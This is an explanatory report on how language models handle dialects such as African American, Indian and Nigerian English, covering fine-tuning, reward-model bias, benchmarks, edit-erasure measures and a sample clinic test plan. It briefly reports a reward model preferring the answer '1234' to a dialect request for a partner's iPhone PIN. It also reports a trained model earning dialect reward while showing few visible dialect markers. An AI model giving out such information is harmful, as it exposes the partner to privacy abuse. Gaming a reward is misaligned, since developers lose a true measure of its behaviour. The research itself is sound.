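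Changing how models divide text into tokens looks less promising. In Yang's comparison, AAE took about seven more tokens per 100 words than standard English, while Indian and Singaporean English took slightly fewer. When Yang split the text into single characters for nine models, the accuracy gap between AAE and standard English widened in five and narrowed in four, so replacing the tokeniser of a finished model evidently does not reliably narrow the gap. All nine had been trained on ordinary tokens, so the experiment does not test how a model trained on characters from the start would perform.

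### Consent to the use of a community's language

Collecting more text raises the question of who has the right to give it away. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) makes twelve recommendations on gathering language data from underrepresented communities outside rich countries. It warns against repeating the exploitative practices of colonial times and recommends partnerships in which communities help design the work.

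Its main example is the Māori of New Zealand, who have set up a data sovereignty network, Te Mana Raraunga. For them, sovereignty means that anyone who uses Māori data must follow Māori standards and laws. A company can negotiate with such a body over how it may use recordings, and stop if the body refuses.

Dialects rarely have anything comparable. Nobody can consent on behalf of everyone who writes Nigerian English, and much of their text is already in newspapers and on public forums. Developers could instead pay individual writers for new material, tell them what it is for, and leave private or semi-private conversation alone. This yields far less text than scraping. The shortfall may matter less for a large national variety, which has plenty of published writing, than for AAE, whose most natural examples are conversations that people never meant to publish.

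### Learning to answer

Supervised fine-tuning can widen gaps that were barely visible before. The best-known evidence, now old, is *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), which tested nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families at successive stages of training. In the dialect test, a model read a transcript of speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English playing a game in which one player gives hints and another guesses a secret word. The model then had to supply the word.

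Before fine-tuning, the Mistral model correctly guessed about 8 per cent of the words in each variety of English. One version of fine-tuning raised this by 29.3 percentage points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. Across the models, the largest gap between varieties grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. The preference training that followed changed much less, although it significantly improved one model's results for American English. Fine-tuning therefore caused most of the damage the study found, although people often cite the study as evidence against preference training.

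"Damage" is also too strong, since the model improved for speakers of all three varieties. Their equal results at the start mean little, because when a model fails more than nine times in ten, its success rates can't differ much between groups. The test also measures knowledge of daily life as well as dialect. In Stanford HAI's example, a Nigerian player described chicken as "what we use to eat our jollof rice", while an American described it as fast food that comes in strips. A model could understand every word of the Nigerian hint and still not know the dish.

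The results for languages were more encouraging. Ryan and colleagues tested models on nine languages and found that fine-tuning intended for English often improved the others. About 13 per cent of the examples used to fine-tune one model, Tülu, turned out not to be in English, although its makers had meant to train an English assistant. Its reading comprehension improved in all nine languages. Another model, Zephyr, learned from examples that were 99.9 per cent English, and it got worse at answering questions in six of the nine. Every model got worse at answering questions in Bengali, which had only 71 examples in Tülu's data and none in Zephyr's. The models differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the examples, but it suggests an inexpensive remedy: including some questions and answers from each variety the model should serve.

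On 245 survey questions, every model's agreement with Americans also rose relative to its agreement with people in Jordan, China and Nigeria, typically by 2 to 5 percentage points. Agreement with Germans and Australians did not change relative to agreement with Americans. The Llama model started out slightly closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion and ended up closer to American opinion.

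### Do reward models penalise dialect?

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested the reward models that guide preference training. They used the 1,843 examples in RewardBench that contain no computer code. Each example has a request, a better answer and a worse one. They converted every request and answer into AAE with two sets of ten rules, one for grammar and one for spellings that reflect pronunciation. A reward model gets an example right if it scores the better answer higher.

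All 17 reward models did worse on the AAE versions, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Average accuracy fell from about 78 to 74 per cent, which means nearly a fifth more mistakes. Some of these mistakes concerned safety. One reward model preferred a refusal when a request for a partner's iPhone PIN was in standard English, but preferred the answer "1234" when the request read "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

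The team next compared the scores that reward models gave the same answer in the two varieties. Every model scored standard English higher, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) from 0.44 to 1.03, which is a moderate to large difference. But this difference largely disappeared on 2,365 pairs written by people, where six models scored standard English higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no clear difference.

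One explanation is that the human-written texts were mostly tweets without a request, which are unlike the material the reward models were trained on. Another is that the rules produced bad AAE. They turned "diversity" into "divusity" and one refusal into "I cannot fulfill no request", which doesn't mean quite the same thing as the original. Reviewers who speak AAE rated the output of the spelling rules as only moderately natural (3 out of 5). Low scores for such text may therefore reflect garbled English rather than AAE. The true penalty for AAE is probably smaller than the main reported effect sizes, and some of the models could have no penalty at all.

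Finally, the researchers tested whether reward models favour answers in the user's dialect. When the request was in AAE, all 17 scored an AAE answer lower than a standard one, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. For most models, this penalty was slightly smaller than when the request was in standard English, so matching the request helped a little, but far too little to change which answer scored higher. This result also has the problem of unnatural text, and it is the least worrying of the three, since many AAE speakers prefer standard replies. The loss of accuracy is harder to excuse, because nobody wants worse judgement about which answer is safe.

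A biased reward model does not always produce a biased chatbot. Ryan and colleagues used a reward model called Starling to score answers to 554 questions such as which country has the best flag. It put the United States above 99.4 per cent of other countries, and its ranking closely matched Americans' views in Gallup polls. Yet the language model trained with Starling ranked countries roughly as it had before. The researchers think this is because such questions seldom came up in preference training. Prompts in dialect are also rare in preference data. Kou and colleagues detected dialect in only 0.81 per cent of the prompts in one open preference dataset and 0.64 per cent in another. A reward model's general bias towards standard English could still affect every answer, because it applies to all prompts.

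Developers cannot simply subtract the bias, because it varies too much. Yang found that reward models scored isolated words unique to AAE higher than those unique to standard English, but penalised AAE in some longer passages, depending on the task and the model.

### Better raters and paired examples

Reward models learn from raters, so hiring raters who speak more language varieties is a natural start. Developers must also decide what to do when those raters disagree. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) built five versions of one dataset, each with a different rule for combining conflicting ratings, on the grounds that every rule assumes something about whose view should count. For example, taking the majority answer can cancel the effect of recruiting minority raters.

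Changing the guidelines for raters may help as much as changing who is recruited. In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that people were less likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive when the instructions drew attention to its dialect. A company could tell raters to judge whether an answer is correct and useful, and to mark down a regional phrase only if the reader would not understand it. Ryan and colleagues add that developers should publish who their raters are. OpenAI did this for an early model, but most makers of preference datasets since then have not.

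Developers can correct the reward model itself by training it on paired examples. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested this on five superficial habits that reward models tend to favour, including length, jargon and vagueness. The researchers took answers that people had rejected, rewrote each to add one of the habits, and labelled the result as worse than the preferred answer. After further training on these pairs, the reward models relied much less on all five habits. The method would have to change for dialect, because the aim is not to teach the model that AAE is better or worse. Each pair would need to contain two equally good answers in different dialects, and the model would be trained to score them equally.

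*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) does something close to this for users' backgrounds. Its roughly 2,500 pairs contain the same request with different demographic details, and training equalises the expected reward across each pair. The researchers first labelled every pair according to whether the detail should affect a correct answer. That step matters for dialect too, because a request for "pants" should lead to different shopping results in London and New York, while a question about tax should get equally good help in British or American English. The paper reports more consistent answers with no loss of quality, but it did not test dialect. For dialect, Kondapally and colleagues tried to equalise scores for paired tweets, with mixed results.

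Kou and colleagues tested whether preference pairs can also teach a model to write in the user's variety. They trained OLMo-2-1B, a very small open model, on added pairs in which the preferred answer was in AAE or Singlish and the rejected one was the same answer in standard English. Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 pairs made no difference to dialect features outside the training examples. With 60,000 pairs, a third of all the preference data, the model's convergence on users rose by 0.043 on average, where 1 would be full matching. The model also began to use dialect in replies to people who had written in standard English, and in some runs it used Singlish features at up to nine times the user's rate.

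The team then designed "calibrated" pairs, which penalise three faults: using less of the variety than the user does, using more, and using it with someone who doesn't use it. With these pairs, convergence again rose on features absent from the training data, and the researchers detected no extra dialect in replies to standard English and no loss in following instructions. This is the best evidence so far that training can adjust a model's variety without caricature, but it concerns only how often the model uses dialect features. Speakers did not rate the replies, which could sound false even if the model used each feature at the right rate.

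### Averages and the worst-off group

Some disagreements between groups are real and no guideline will remove them. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) argues that a single reward function cannot represent such groups, and proposes a separate one for each. The developer must then combine them. Let R_g be the average reward that group g gets from a model, and w_g the group's share of users. Ordinary training roughly amounts to choosing the model with the highest average:

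maximise w_1 R_1 + w_2 R_2 + …

The max-min rule instead chooses the model that is best for whichever group does worst:

maximise the smallest of R_1, R_2, …

In both cases the developer also subtracts the usual penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model.

Suppose 80 per cent of an email tool's users follow American office norms and 20 per cent follow Indian ones, and each group would rate three ways of editing as follows.

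| What the tool does | American norms | Indian norms | Weighted average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces local phrases | 9 | 3 | 7.8 | 3 |
| Leaves phrases alone | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7 |
| Adds Indian phrases | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 2 |

A model trained to maximise average satisfaction would learn to replace local phrases, because the larger group likes brisk editing. Under a max-min rule, which maximises the satisfaction of the least satisfied group, it would learn to keep them. The max-min rule seems right here, since the majority gives up little and the minority gains a lot.

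One can easily construct a case where the max-min rule looks foolish. If the only alternative to replacing phrases were a tool that both groups rated 3.1, the rule would choose that tool, even though ratings would fall by 5.9 points for four fifths of users and rise by only 0.1 for the rest. A developer could soften the rule by giving the worst-off group's rating extra weight without letting it alone decide the choice.

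The rule also requires a common scale for comparing groups' scores, which the Bradley–Terry model doesn't provide. The model uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all of one group's scores would leave every prediction about that group unchanged but could change which group counts as worst off. Somebody therefore has to decide what a score of 7, for example, means for each group.

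The training algorithm itself can cause problems. A popular method called GRPO scores several answers to a request and compares each score with the batch average. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that this comparison is structurally flawed when rewards come from people with different preferences, and proposes a modified version. The theory of personalisation suggests that a separate model for each user would avoid much of the compromise between users' preferences, but this would require more information about each user.

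### Instructions and norms at the time of use

A deployer can change a model's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, without retraining the model. Kou and colleagues found that general instructions can lead a model to produce AAE, but such instructions barely moved the Indian models towards Indian values.

More specific instructions help more. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) tested seven small open models on about 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries. The models had to decide whether a character's behaviour fitted local etiquette, broke it, or did neither. Their accuracy averaged 49 per cent when given only the country and 67 per cent when the prompt also stated the relevant norm. Stating the norm also made performance more even across cultures, raising accuracy for the average cultural group from 90.5 to 96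 per cent of accuracy for English-speaking countries.

The researchers then had models debate in pairs. Each gave a verdict, commented on the other's and reconsidered its own. If they still disagreed, a larger model acted as judge. Accuracy rose to 76 per cent on average, and the average group reached 97 per cent of the English-speaking figure. The judge scored 79 per cent when it answered alone with the norm in its prompt, and only a few pairs beat that. Ki and colleagues emphasise that small models can approach the performance of a much larger one, but someone who can already run the judge would usually do better to ask it directly. The debate is more useful as evidence that models with different training make different mistakes.

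Most of the gain came from stating the norm, which somebody had already looked up for the test. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (November 2026) tried to remove that dependence. They trained one model only to work out which norms apply to a situation, and passed its notes to a second model that writes the reply. The training set had 1,290 examples built from 610 norms in 124 countries and regions. Many norms appeared in three versions: one before anybody has acted, one where a person follows the norm and one where a person breaks it. This was meant to teach the model to tell the norm from the behaviour. In the paper's example, a user asks for advice about sunscreen, and the notes lead the second model to add advice about suitable clothing.

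On the SafeWorld test, the share of replies that mentioned at least one relevant norm rose from 52 to 77 per cent. The same notes helped all 14 models tested as writers, and the smallest models gained most. On a second set of questions, CultureBank, the share of replies that mentioned a relevant norm hardly changed (81.3 to 81.6 per cent), though a larger fraction of what the replies said about norms was correct.

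An AI judge gave these scores. When two people checked replies to 50 of the SafeWorld questions, NORMCRAFT was again clearly better than no notes, scoring 73 per cent against 51. But an untrained version of the note-writing model that had seen only three examples scored 75. The difference between 73 and 75 is well within chance, so the human check supports supplying norms but gives no evidence that the special training was necessary.

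A reply also earns credit for mentioning a norm whether or not the user needed to hear it. A user who asks about sunscreen may find advice on modest clothing presumptuous, particularly if they live in the country and have their own view of its customs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such notes can make a country look uniform or a common practice seem obligatory. They recommend that users be able to explain their circumstances, dispute a norm or decline advice that relies on it. Users can do this only if the product shows them the norm, which is one advantage of writing it down as a separate step.

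### What the user sees

Product design can solve some problems that training does not, because it lets users decide instead of leaving the choice to the model's predictions. None of the studies above tested the following controls with speakers, so the argument for them relies on interviews and on the errors models make when editing.

An editing tool could preserve the user's phrasing by default. If asked to check the grammar of "Kindly do the needful and revert back at the earliest", it would leave the sentence unchanged. Developers can support this by instructing the model to preserve particular phrases or by limiting which words it may change. A request to make the email "more professional" is vaguer, so the tool could ask who will read it. The sentence needs little work for a colleague in Mumbai, but "revert" might confuse a client in Boston.

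Letting users choose a language variety in a visible setting would help for the same reason. Users should be able to set it for each document or conversation, not only for the whole account, since the same person may write to both Mumbai and Boston in one day. The setting could also separate spelling and vocabulary from grammar, so that a user can have "organise" and "hot press" without the chatbot imitating their speech. It should affect what the model writes but not how well it understands the user.

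Many people never open a settings menu, so the default matters even when they can change it. A short question the first time someone asks for an edit would reach more of them, but asking every time would soon become a nuisance.

The tool should also show each change and the reason for it. Marking changes lets a writer catch an edit that reverses their argument, as one did in the essay on self-driving cars. The reasons need careful wording, because "incorrect" fairly describes "teh" but not "do the needful". A note such as "Some American readers may not know this phrase" is accurate, leaves the decision to the writer, and helps people who want to learn the standard. Because a model can invent a plausible reason, a company would do better to write the common explanations in advance, with help from linguists and speakers.

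A job applicant has no control over a screening tool, so the employer has to act. For example, the employer could have the tool score each application both as written and in a standardised version, and send it to a person if the scores differ. The standardised version might lose some of the applicant's meaning, so it should be used to flag applications for review, not to replace the original.

### Costs and side effects

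Every remedy is harder because data are scarce and often poor. Annotators found features of AAE in some C4 texts, but judged 51 per cent of those texts unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of that 51 per cent did not seem to be written by a person, and others were company posts with lines such as "Ball out by clicking the link below". About 12 per cent of the texts with AAE features shared long phrases with hip-hop lyrics. A developer who added more such text could teach a model to sound like an advertisement or a song. The annotators also judged a quarter of the texts to reinforce stereotypes, but they agreed with one another no more than chance would predict, so that figure is unreliable, and three people are too few to decide what is demeaning.

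Artificial targets can also fail more subtly, when a model scores well without writing anything that people would recognise as the intended variety of English. *DiaLLM* (2026) trained models with a reward for using features that eWAVE lists for a variety. In two of three model families, the method that earned the most reward produced the fewest visible markers of dialect. Many of the listed features occur in several varieties, and some remind readers more strongly of a different one.

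Aligning models with diverse norms creates privacy risks even when it works well. Text that communities did not agree to share can resurface in a model's output, and Mire and colleagues warn that a system that understands African American English (AAE) better could also make surveillance of its speakers easier. Training a separate reward model for each group also requires data on who belongs to which group. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) studies a partial solution, in which each group keeps its own reward model and a central server sends out draft answers and receives only scores. Groups then don't have to share their raw preferences, but somebody still has to define the groups, and a person who belongs to two of them may not fit well in either.

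Gains in one setting may also fail to carry over to others. In the NORMCRAFT experiments, one rival method fine-tuned the writing model itself on good open-ended answers. This raised the model's score on SafeWorld from 52 to 59 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about social life from 94 to 83.5 per cent.

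## How can anyone tell whether a model respects diverse norms?

Training that improves a model on one test can make it worse on another, so a developer has to choose carefully what to measure. Editing is the easiest task to test, because the edit can be compared with the writer's draft. A tester can count how many local expressions remain, or check whether readers can tell as much about the writer from the edit as they could from the draft. These two methods can give opposite results for the same edit.

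### Counting what an edit removes

Navneet and colleagues count expressions. They compiled a list of 108 markers of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English and used a program to find them in each text before and after editing. Their measure is the Identity Erasure Rate (IER):

IER = (markers in the original − markers in the edited text) / markers in the original

If an email contains "kindly", "do the needful" and "revert back", and the edited version keeps only "revert back", the rate is (3 − 1) / 3 = 0.67. The rate ranges from 0, when the edit keeps every marker, to 1, when it removes them all. A text without markers has no rate, because the formula would divide by zero.

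Five small open models each edited 1,490 texts under three different instructions, producing 22,350 edited texts. When told to make a text more professional and grammatically correct, the models removed 71.5 per cent of pragmatic markers such as "kindly", 56.3 per cent of grammatical markers such as "discuss about", and 37.1 per cent of local words such as "prepone". Asking them to preserve the writer's cultural voice and regional expressions lowered the average IER by 29 per cent. In a trial on 200 texts, constrained decoding, which makes a model copy chosen phrases into its output, lowered the IER by 47 per cent.

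The paper's main finding is that models erased about 10 per cent of markers on average. But by its own count, 1,657 of 3,120 markers (53 per cent) disappeared under the "professional" instruction. Texts without any markers probably explain the difference. According to the paper, every text contained at least one marker, but there were only 624 markers in all 1,490 texts. Even without the 539 American texts, which served as a comparison, there are 951 texts, too many for each to contain one of the 624 markers. The averages cover all 1,490 texts, so the researchers seem to have counted a text with no markers as a text that lost nothing. If all the markers were in about 320 texts, a 53 per cent loss in those texts would produce the 11.6 per cent average that the paper reports for this instruction. The 53 per cent figure is more relevant to people who use such expressions.

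A model can have a low IER and still edit badly. Qwen3-8B had the lowest rate of the five models, at 3.5 per cent, but its versions were also the least similar in meaning to the originals, with an average score of 0.59, where 1 means identical. Mistral-7B had the highest rate, 20.5 per cent, and the highest similarity, 0.86. A model that left the text unchanged would get a perfect score on both measures. The IER also cannot detect caricature, since a model that turned one "lah" into three would score (1 − 3) / 1 = −2, which is better than the 0 it would get for changing nothing.

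The measure also doesn't show whether a preserved word still has its original effect. Navneet and colleagues describe cases of "false preservation", in which "kindly" stays but the rewritten sentence no longer conveys deference. For Mistral-7B, the share of such cases rose from 8 to 23 per cent under the preservation instruction, so part of the 29 per cent improvement may be superficial. Constrained decoding improves the score partly by design, because it copies the phrases that the measure counts.

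Most importantly, the researchers did not ask speakers of the three varieties what they thought of the edits. They had another language model check whether markers had survived, and it agreed with the program 89 per cent of the time. This supports the count but does not show that the losses mattered to anyone. The evidence on Nigerian English is especially limited because it comes from only 89 texts.

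### Measuring what readers can still tell

Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, measure the effect on readers instead. Their test suite, MEZZO, uses messages that people have already rated for six social signals: toxicity (roughly, hostility), politeness, distress, empathy, irony and strength of emotion. One model polishes each message. A second model, trained to estimate the same signal, acts as the reader and scores both the original and the polished version. The main measure is retention:

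retention = correlation of the reader's scores with the human ratings, for polished messages / the same correlation for the originals

For toxicity, the correlation was 0.830 on the original messages and 0.345 after Llama-3.1-8B polished them, so retention was 0.345 / 0.830, or 42 per cent. Qwen3-14B received the same request and kept between 94 and 105 per cent of every social signal. A figure above 100 means the reader did slightly better on the polished messages, which may be chance.

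Llama lost more partly because it rewrote more, changing 36 per cent of tokens while Qwen changed 10 per cent. But translating the messages into German and back changed 21 per cent of tokens, and retention still stayed between 89 and 100 per cent. Polishing does more damage because it specifically removes the features that reveal hostility. Llama removed swearing from 82 per cent of the messages that contained it, and repeated punctuation from 84 per cent.

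Low retention can have two causes, which Chen and Chen call shift and collapse. In a shift, a model might always replace insults with "I am disappointed". Readers would miss the hostility at first but could learn what the phrase stood for. In a collapse, the model might turn a mild complaint and a furious one into the same sentence, and readers could not tell them apart however much practice they had.

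To separate the two, Chen and Chen trained a new reader on polished messages. Its correlation with the human ratings was 0.533, so it recovered (0.533 − 0.345) / (0.830 − 0.345), or 39 per cent, of the correlation the first reader had lost. For politeness, it recovered 54 per cent. The new reader had the same design as the first and learned from at most 4,000 messages, so a more capable reader, or a colleague who knows the writer, might recover more. Chen and Chen therefore go too far when they treat the rest as information that no reader could recover.

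Whether a loss is bad depends on whose interests count. People who ask a tool to polish an angry message usually want to sound less angry, so keeping only 42 per cent of the anger signal may suit them, even if it makes a moderator's job harder. Losing signs of distress is more worrying. Llama kept 86 per cent of that signal, but the reader rated polished texts as more distressed than the originals, and the increase was largest for the calmest writers. If the same thing happened to patients' messages, calm and distressed patients would become harder to tell apart. But the texts were reactions to news stories, so this is only a hypothesis about patients.

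How much Llama changed the text also depended heavily on the wording of the request. When users asked it only to fix the grammar, it changed 6 per cent of tokens and kept at least 98 per cent of every signal. When they asked it to make the text sound more professional, it changed 63 per cent of tokens and kept only 28 per cent of the toxicity signal and 42 per cent of the politeness signal.

MEZZO does not test varieties of English, and all its readers are models, but its method could be adapted. Indian office workers could write emails and record how much respect they meant to show, and their colleagues could then judge the respect shown in the original and edited versions. If the correlation between intended and perceived respect fell from 0.8 for the originals to 0.4 for the edited versions, retention would be 50 per cent. If it stayed at 0.8, removing "kindly" would not have made the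 emails less informative about respect, although the IER would count each removal as erasure. Readers in Boston might give different results from readers in Mumbai, so the tester has to choose readers like those the writer is addressing.

Counting markers is still useful because it is easy enough to repeat every time a developer updates a model, and because writers may care about keeping their own phrases even if readers would not notice the difference. A developer could bring in human readers when the count changes.

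### What do scores on cultural benchmarks mean?

Researchers test whether a model knows social customs with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. Tests of editing do not measure this knowledge. One of the best-known benchmarks, *NormAd* (2024), has about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The model has to say whether a character's behaviour is acceptable, unacceptable or neither. Depending on the version of the test, it is given the relevant rule, a country with a general value, or only the name of a country.

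*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on a corrected version of the benchmark. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 92.8 per cent when given the rule and 65.3 per cent when given only the country. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 89.5 and 55.9 per cent. Most of the drop comes from how the benchmark's creators produced the stories labelled "neither", rather than from ignorance of local customs.

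They made these 797 stories by pairing each one with an unrelated rule. In one, a guest greets her host and thanks her before leaving, and the rule is about wearing neat clothes. A model given the rule has good reason to answer "neither", but a model given only the story and the word "Peru" has no information about the rule, so it will naturally answer that her behaviour is acceptable. Given only the country, Gemini got none of these 797 stories right. Its accuracy on the other 1,818 works out at about 94 per cent.

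The problem also affects an earlier finding by Ki and colleagues, who used these stories and found that small models did better when the prompt stated the norm. Some of that gain probably came from the stated norm making the "neither" stories answerable. Singh and colleagues recommend asking separately whether the rule applies and whether the behaviour follows it. When given the rule, both of the leading models they tested could distinguish these questions. Five small open models mostly could not, and tended to say that a rule did not apply when a character had broken it.

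Other benchmarks test everyday knowledge. *BLEnD* (2024) covers 16 countries and regions with questions such as what time people usually have dinner. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended it to 33 combinations of language and culture. On the new questions, GPT-4.1 scored 92.7 per cent when choosing from four options and 59.5 per cent when writing a short answer. Multiple choice is easier partly because the wrong options are typical answers from other countries, which a model can rule out. A company could therefore claim that the same model knows about 90 or 60 per cent of the material, depending on which format it reports.

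Scores also varied widely around the average. GPT-4.1's short answers were right 85 per cent of the time for Singapore in English, but only 31 per cent of the time for Morocco in Arabic. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, since a program compared each answer with a list of accepted words. When one team had people check its Persian answers, their score was 18 percentage points higher than the program's. Several entries got perfect or nearly perfect scores on the original questions, which have been public since 2024, so the organisers suspect that some newer models had trained on them.

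Low scores can be just as misleading. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions about practical situations in 51 regions. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search scored highest, at 44.5 per cent. But the researchers chose difficult questions and dropped any that all 15 of their test set-ups answered correctly, so the score does not show how often an ordinary user would get a wrong answer.

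Scores also go out of date quickly. On the harder version of *CulturalBench* (2024), people scored 92.4 per cent and the best model 61.5, but that model is now more than two years old. More recent results are higher but still uneven. On *Macaron* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 67 and 94 per cent depending on the language, and did worst in Amharic. On questions about images of contemporary life in Poland in the Polish benchmark *PUMA* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 36 per cent and the newer Claude Fable 5 scored 62, so a gap that existed in the spring may be much smaller by the end of the year.

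None of these benchmarks tests whether a model leaves "kindly" in an email, or how it judges the person who wrote it.

### Surveys that change with the wording

Questions about values have no correct answers, so researchers usually compare a model's answers with those that people gave in surveys. This assumes that a model answers consistently, but often it does not. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell gave five models 180 survey questions and varied only the presentation, for example by reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words. Such changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey. A model's answers may therefore seem to match a different country's just because the options are listed in reverse.

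Tone can matter as well. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions that researchers use to place countries on a map of values. They gave the instructions in a neutral, friendly or combative tone, and for one model this alone changed its position by 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between some countries. They then calculated a ratio for each model and question:

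noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

A ratio above 1 means that noise is larger than the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 measurable combinations (42 per cent).

That percentage depends on some strict choices. Suppose the two sources of noise are 0.3 and 0.4, and the variation between models is 0.6. Adding the noise gives a ratio of 0.7 / 0.6, or 1.17, which fails the test. But if the two sources are independent, they are usually combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.83, and passes. The denominator also measures how much models differ from one another, not how much they differ from countries. If every model gave almost the same answer, even a tiny amount of noise would produce a high ratio.

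The broad pattern held up better than the exact positions. With neutral instructions, all ten models that answered enough questions landed in the half of the map that contains most Western countries. So studies that use such maps are more reliable about the general direction of a model's values than about which country it most resembles. This applies to Agarwal and colleagues' finding that models built for India were farther from India on the map than the United States was.

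Researchers can reduce these problems by repeating each question, varying its wording, reversing the options and reporting the full range of results. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that taking only a model's most likely answer distorts estimates of how well it matches a population. Even a stable survey result may not predict behaviour. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) cites research by Shen and colleagues showing that the values models express on such tests correlate only weakly with what they do in realistic situations. To find out how a model advises a wife whose family wants her to give up her job, a developer should test the advice itself.

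### Translated and locally written questions

Many benchmarks start in English. For most of the new places in BLEnD, the organisers translated or adapted existing questions and then collected answers from at least five local people. For example, a question about school snacks in the United States became one about school snacks in Australia. Reusing questions makes scores easier to compare between countries, and the answers are still local. But a subject can be missing from every country's test because nobody thought of it when writing the original questions.

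In health, such gaps could be dangerous. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* that a test translated from English might neglect tuberculosis, which is much more common in India than in most Western countries. A company that has pledged to evaluate its models in more languages could translate an English test into Hindi and still not learn whether its model can answer the questions Indian patients ask.

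Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach with *Samiksha*, a health test described in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*. They first interviewed representatives of five Indian health organisations about what people ask and what makes a good answer. They then paid 15 speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam to write 810 questions based on their own lives. One person had heard that papaya leaves cure dengue. Another asked what to do when the older women at home recommended breastfeeding straight after birth but the hospital's doctors prevented it. Questions like these involve family authority and local remedies as well as medicine, and a translated exam would probably miss them.

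Bhatia and colleagues describe Samiksha as a project created with community health workers. Hamna and colleagues describe a smaller role for those workers. The organisations shared their observations, such as health workers preferring short answers and patients wanting longer, more reassuring ones, but ordinary chatbot users wrote the questions.

The team also tried adapting 260 English questions from a real chatbot into each language, but left them out of the final test because many depended on earlier parts of a conversation and some required specialist knowledge to translate. One asked how to take "the shadow pill", which probably refers to Chhaya, an Indian contraceptive whose name means "shadow". Locally written questions have problems too. After seeing an example about snakebite, several writers produced questions about rat bites. People also tend to invent fewer urgent questions than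 patients send, so Hamna and colleagues suggest combining invented questions with real ones.

### Can models do the grading?

Someone also has to judge the answers, and human raters are slow and expensive. Hamna and colleagues had 23 native speakers rate the answers of three models for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and had GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M do the same. The two model graders' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with the human scores. The model graders gave almost every answer close to full marks, while the native speakers noticed missing information and awkward language.

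The low correlation does not prove that the people were right, because a grader that gives nearly everything the same high score will correlate poorly with anyone else's scores. The human raters were also not medical experts and said accuracy was hard to judge. But the graders disagreed with people even on which model was best. In direct comparisons, people preferred Qwen3's answers, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M's. All the judges ranked Llama last, so a model grader may be good enough to identify a clearly weaker system but not to choose between two good ones.

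A grading guide can cause similar errors. In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's HealthBench to test a chatbot on sexual and reproductive health for an underserved community in India. Local annotators and public health experts found many of the answers medically accurate and suited to the community, qualities the benchmark had not captured. A developer that relied on the benchmark to improve the chatbot might have made it less useful to its patients.

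Using a model as a grader is less risky when answers are short and factual. CulturALL used GPT-4o as a grader, but only to check whether answers matched those supplied by the researchers. The risk is greater when the grader has to judge whether a reply is respectful, because a grader trained on the same preferences as the model under test may apply the same standard of good manners. Developers should first compare the grader's scores with those of local people on a sample of answers and publish how closely they agree. They can also give the grader the same answer in two language varieties to see whether the score changes.

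### An illustrative test plan

Suppose a group of clinics in Nigeria wants to offer patients an assistant that answers written health questions, estimates how urgent a complaint is and edits messages to nurses. Many patients write in Nigerian English. The plan below shows how the clinics could test the assistant on each of the four tasks. It is not an established standard, and its numbers are starting points that doctors and patients should discuss before anyone sees the results.

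| Task | Sample | Pass mark | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 400 questions, each in Nigerian English and in standard British English | Accuracy at most 5 percentage points lower for Nigerian English, after allowing for sampling error | Two Nigerian clinicians per question |
| Judging | 300 emergencies and 300 minor complaints, each in both varieties | No emergency missed in either variety, and at most 10 per cent of minor complaints treated as emergencies in either | Nigerian doctors, who agree on the right level of urgency in advance |
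| Editing | 700 messages to nurses, with a request to correct only the spelling | No medical fact changed, at least 95 per cent of local expressions kept, and at least 90 per cent retention of how worried the writer was | The writers for facts and expressions, and nurses for worry |
| Writing | 200 answers, each read by three patients | Patients can explain what to do next in at least 90 per cent of readings and find the answer condescending in at most 5 per cent, and no answer is dangerous | Patients, and clinicians for safety |

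For the understanding test, Nigerian patients would write the questions and clinicians would check that both versions described the same symptoms. In Nigeria, for example, "My daughter has been purging since morning" usually means that she has diarrhoea. A model that took "purging" to mean deliberate vomiting could give advice about an eating disorder.

Small samples would make this test unreliable. Suppose that, out of 400 questions, the assistant understands only the British version of 14 and only the Nigerian version of 6. The gap is 8 questions, or 2 percentage points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs up to about 4.2 points, so the assistant passes. With 100 questions and the same proportions, the interval would run up to about 6.4 points, and the clinics could not rule out a gap larger than 5 points.

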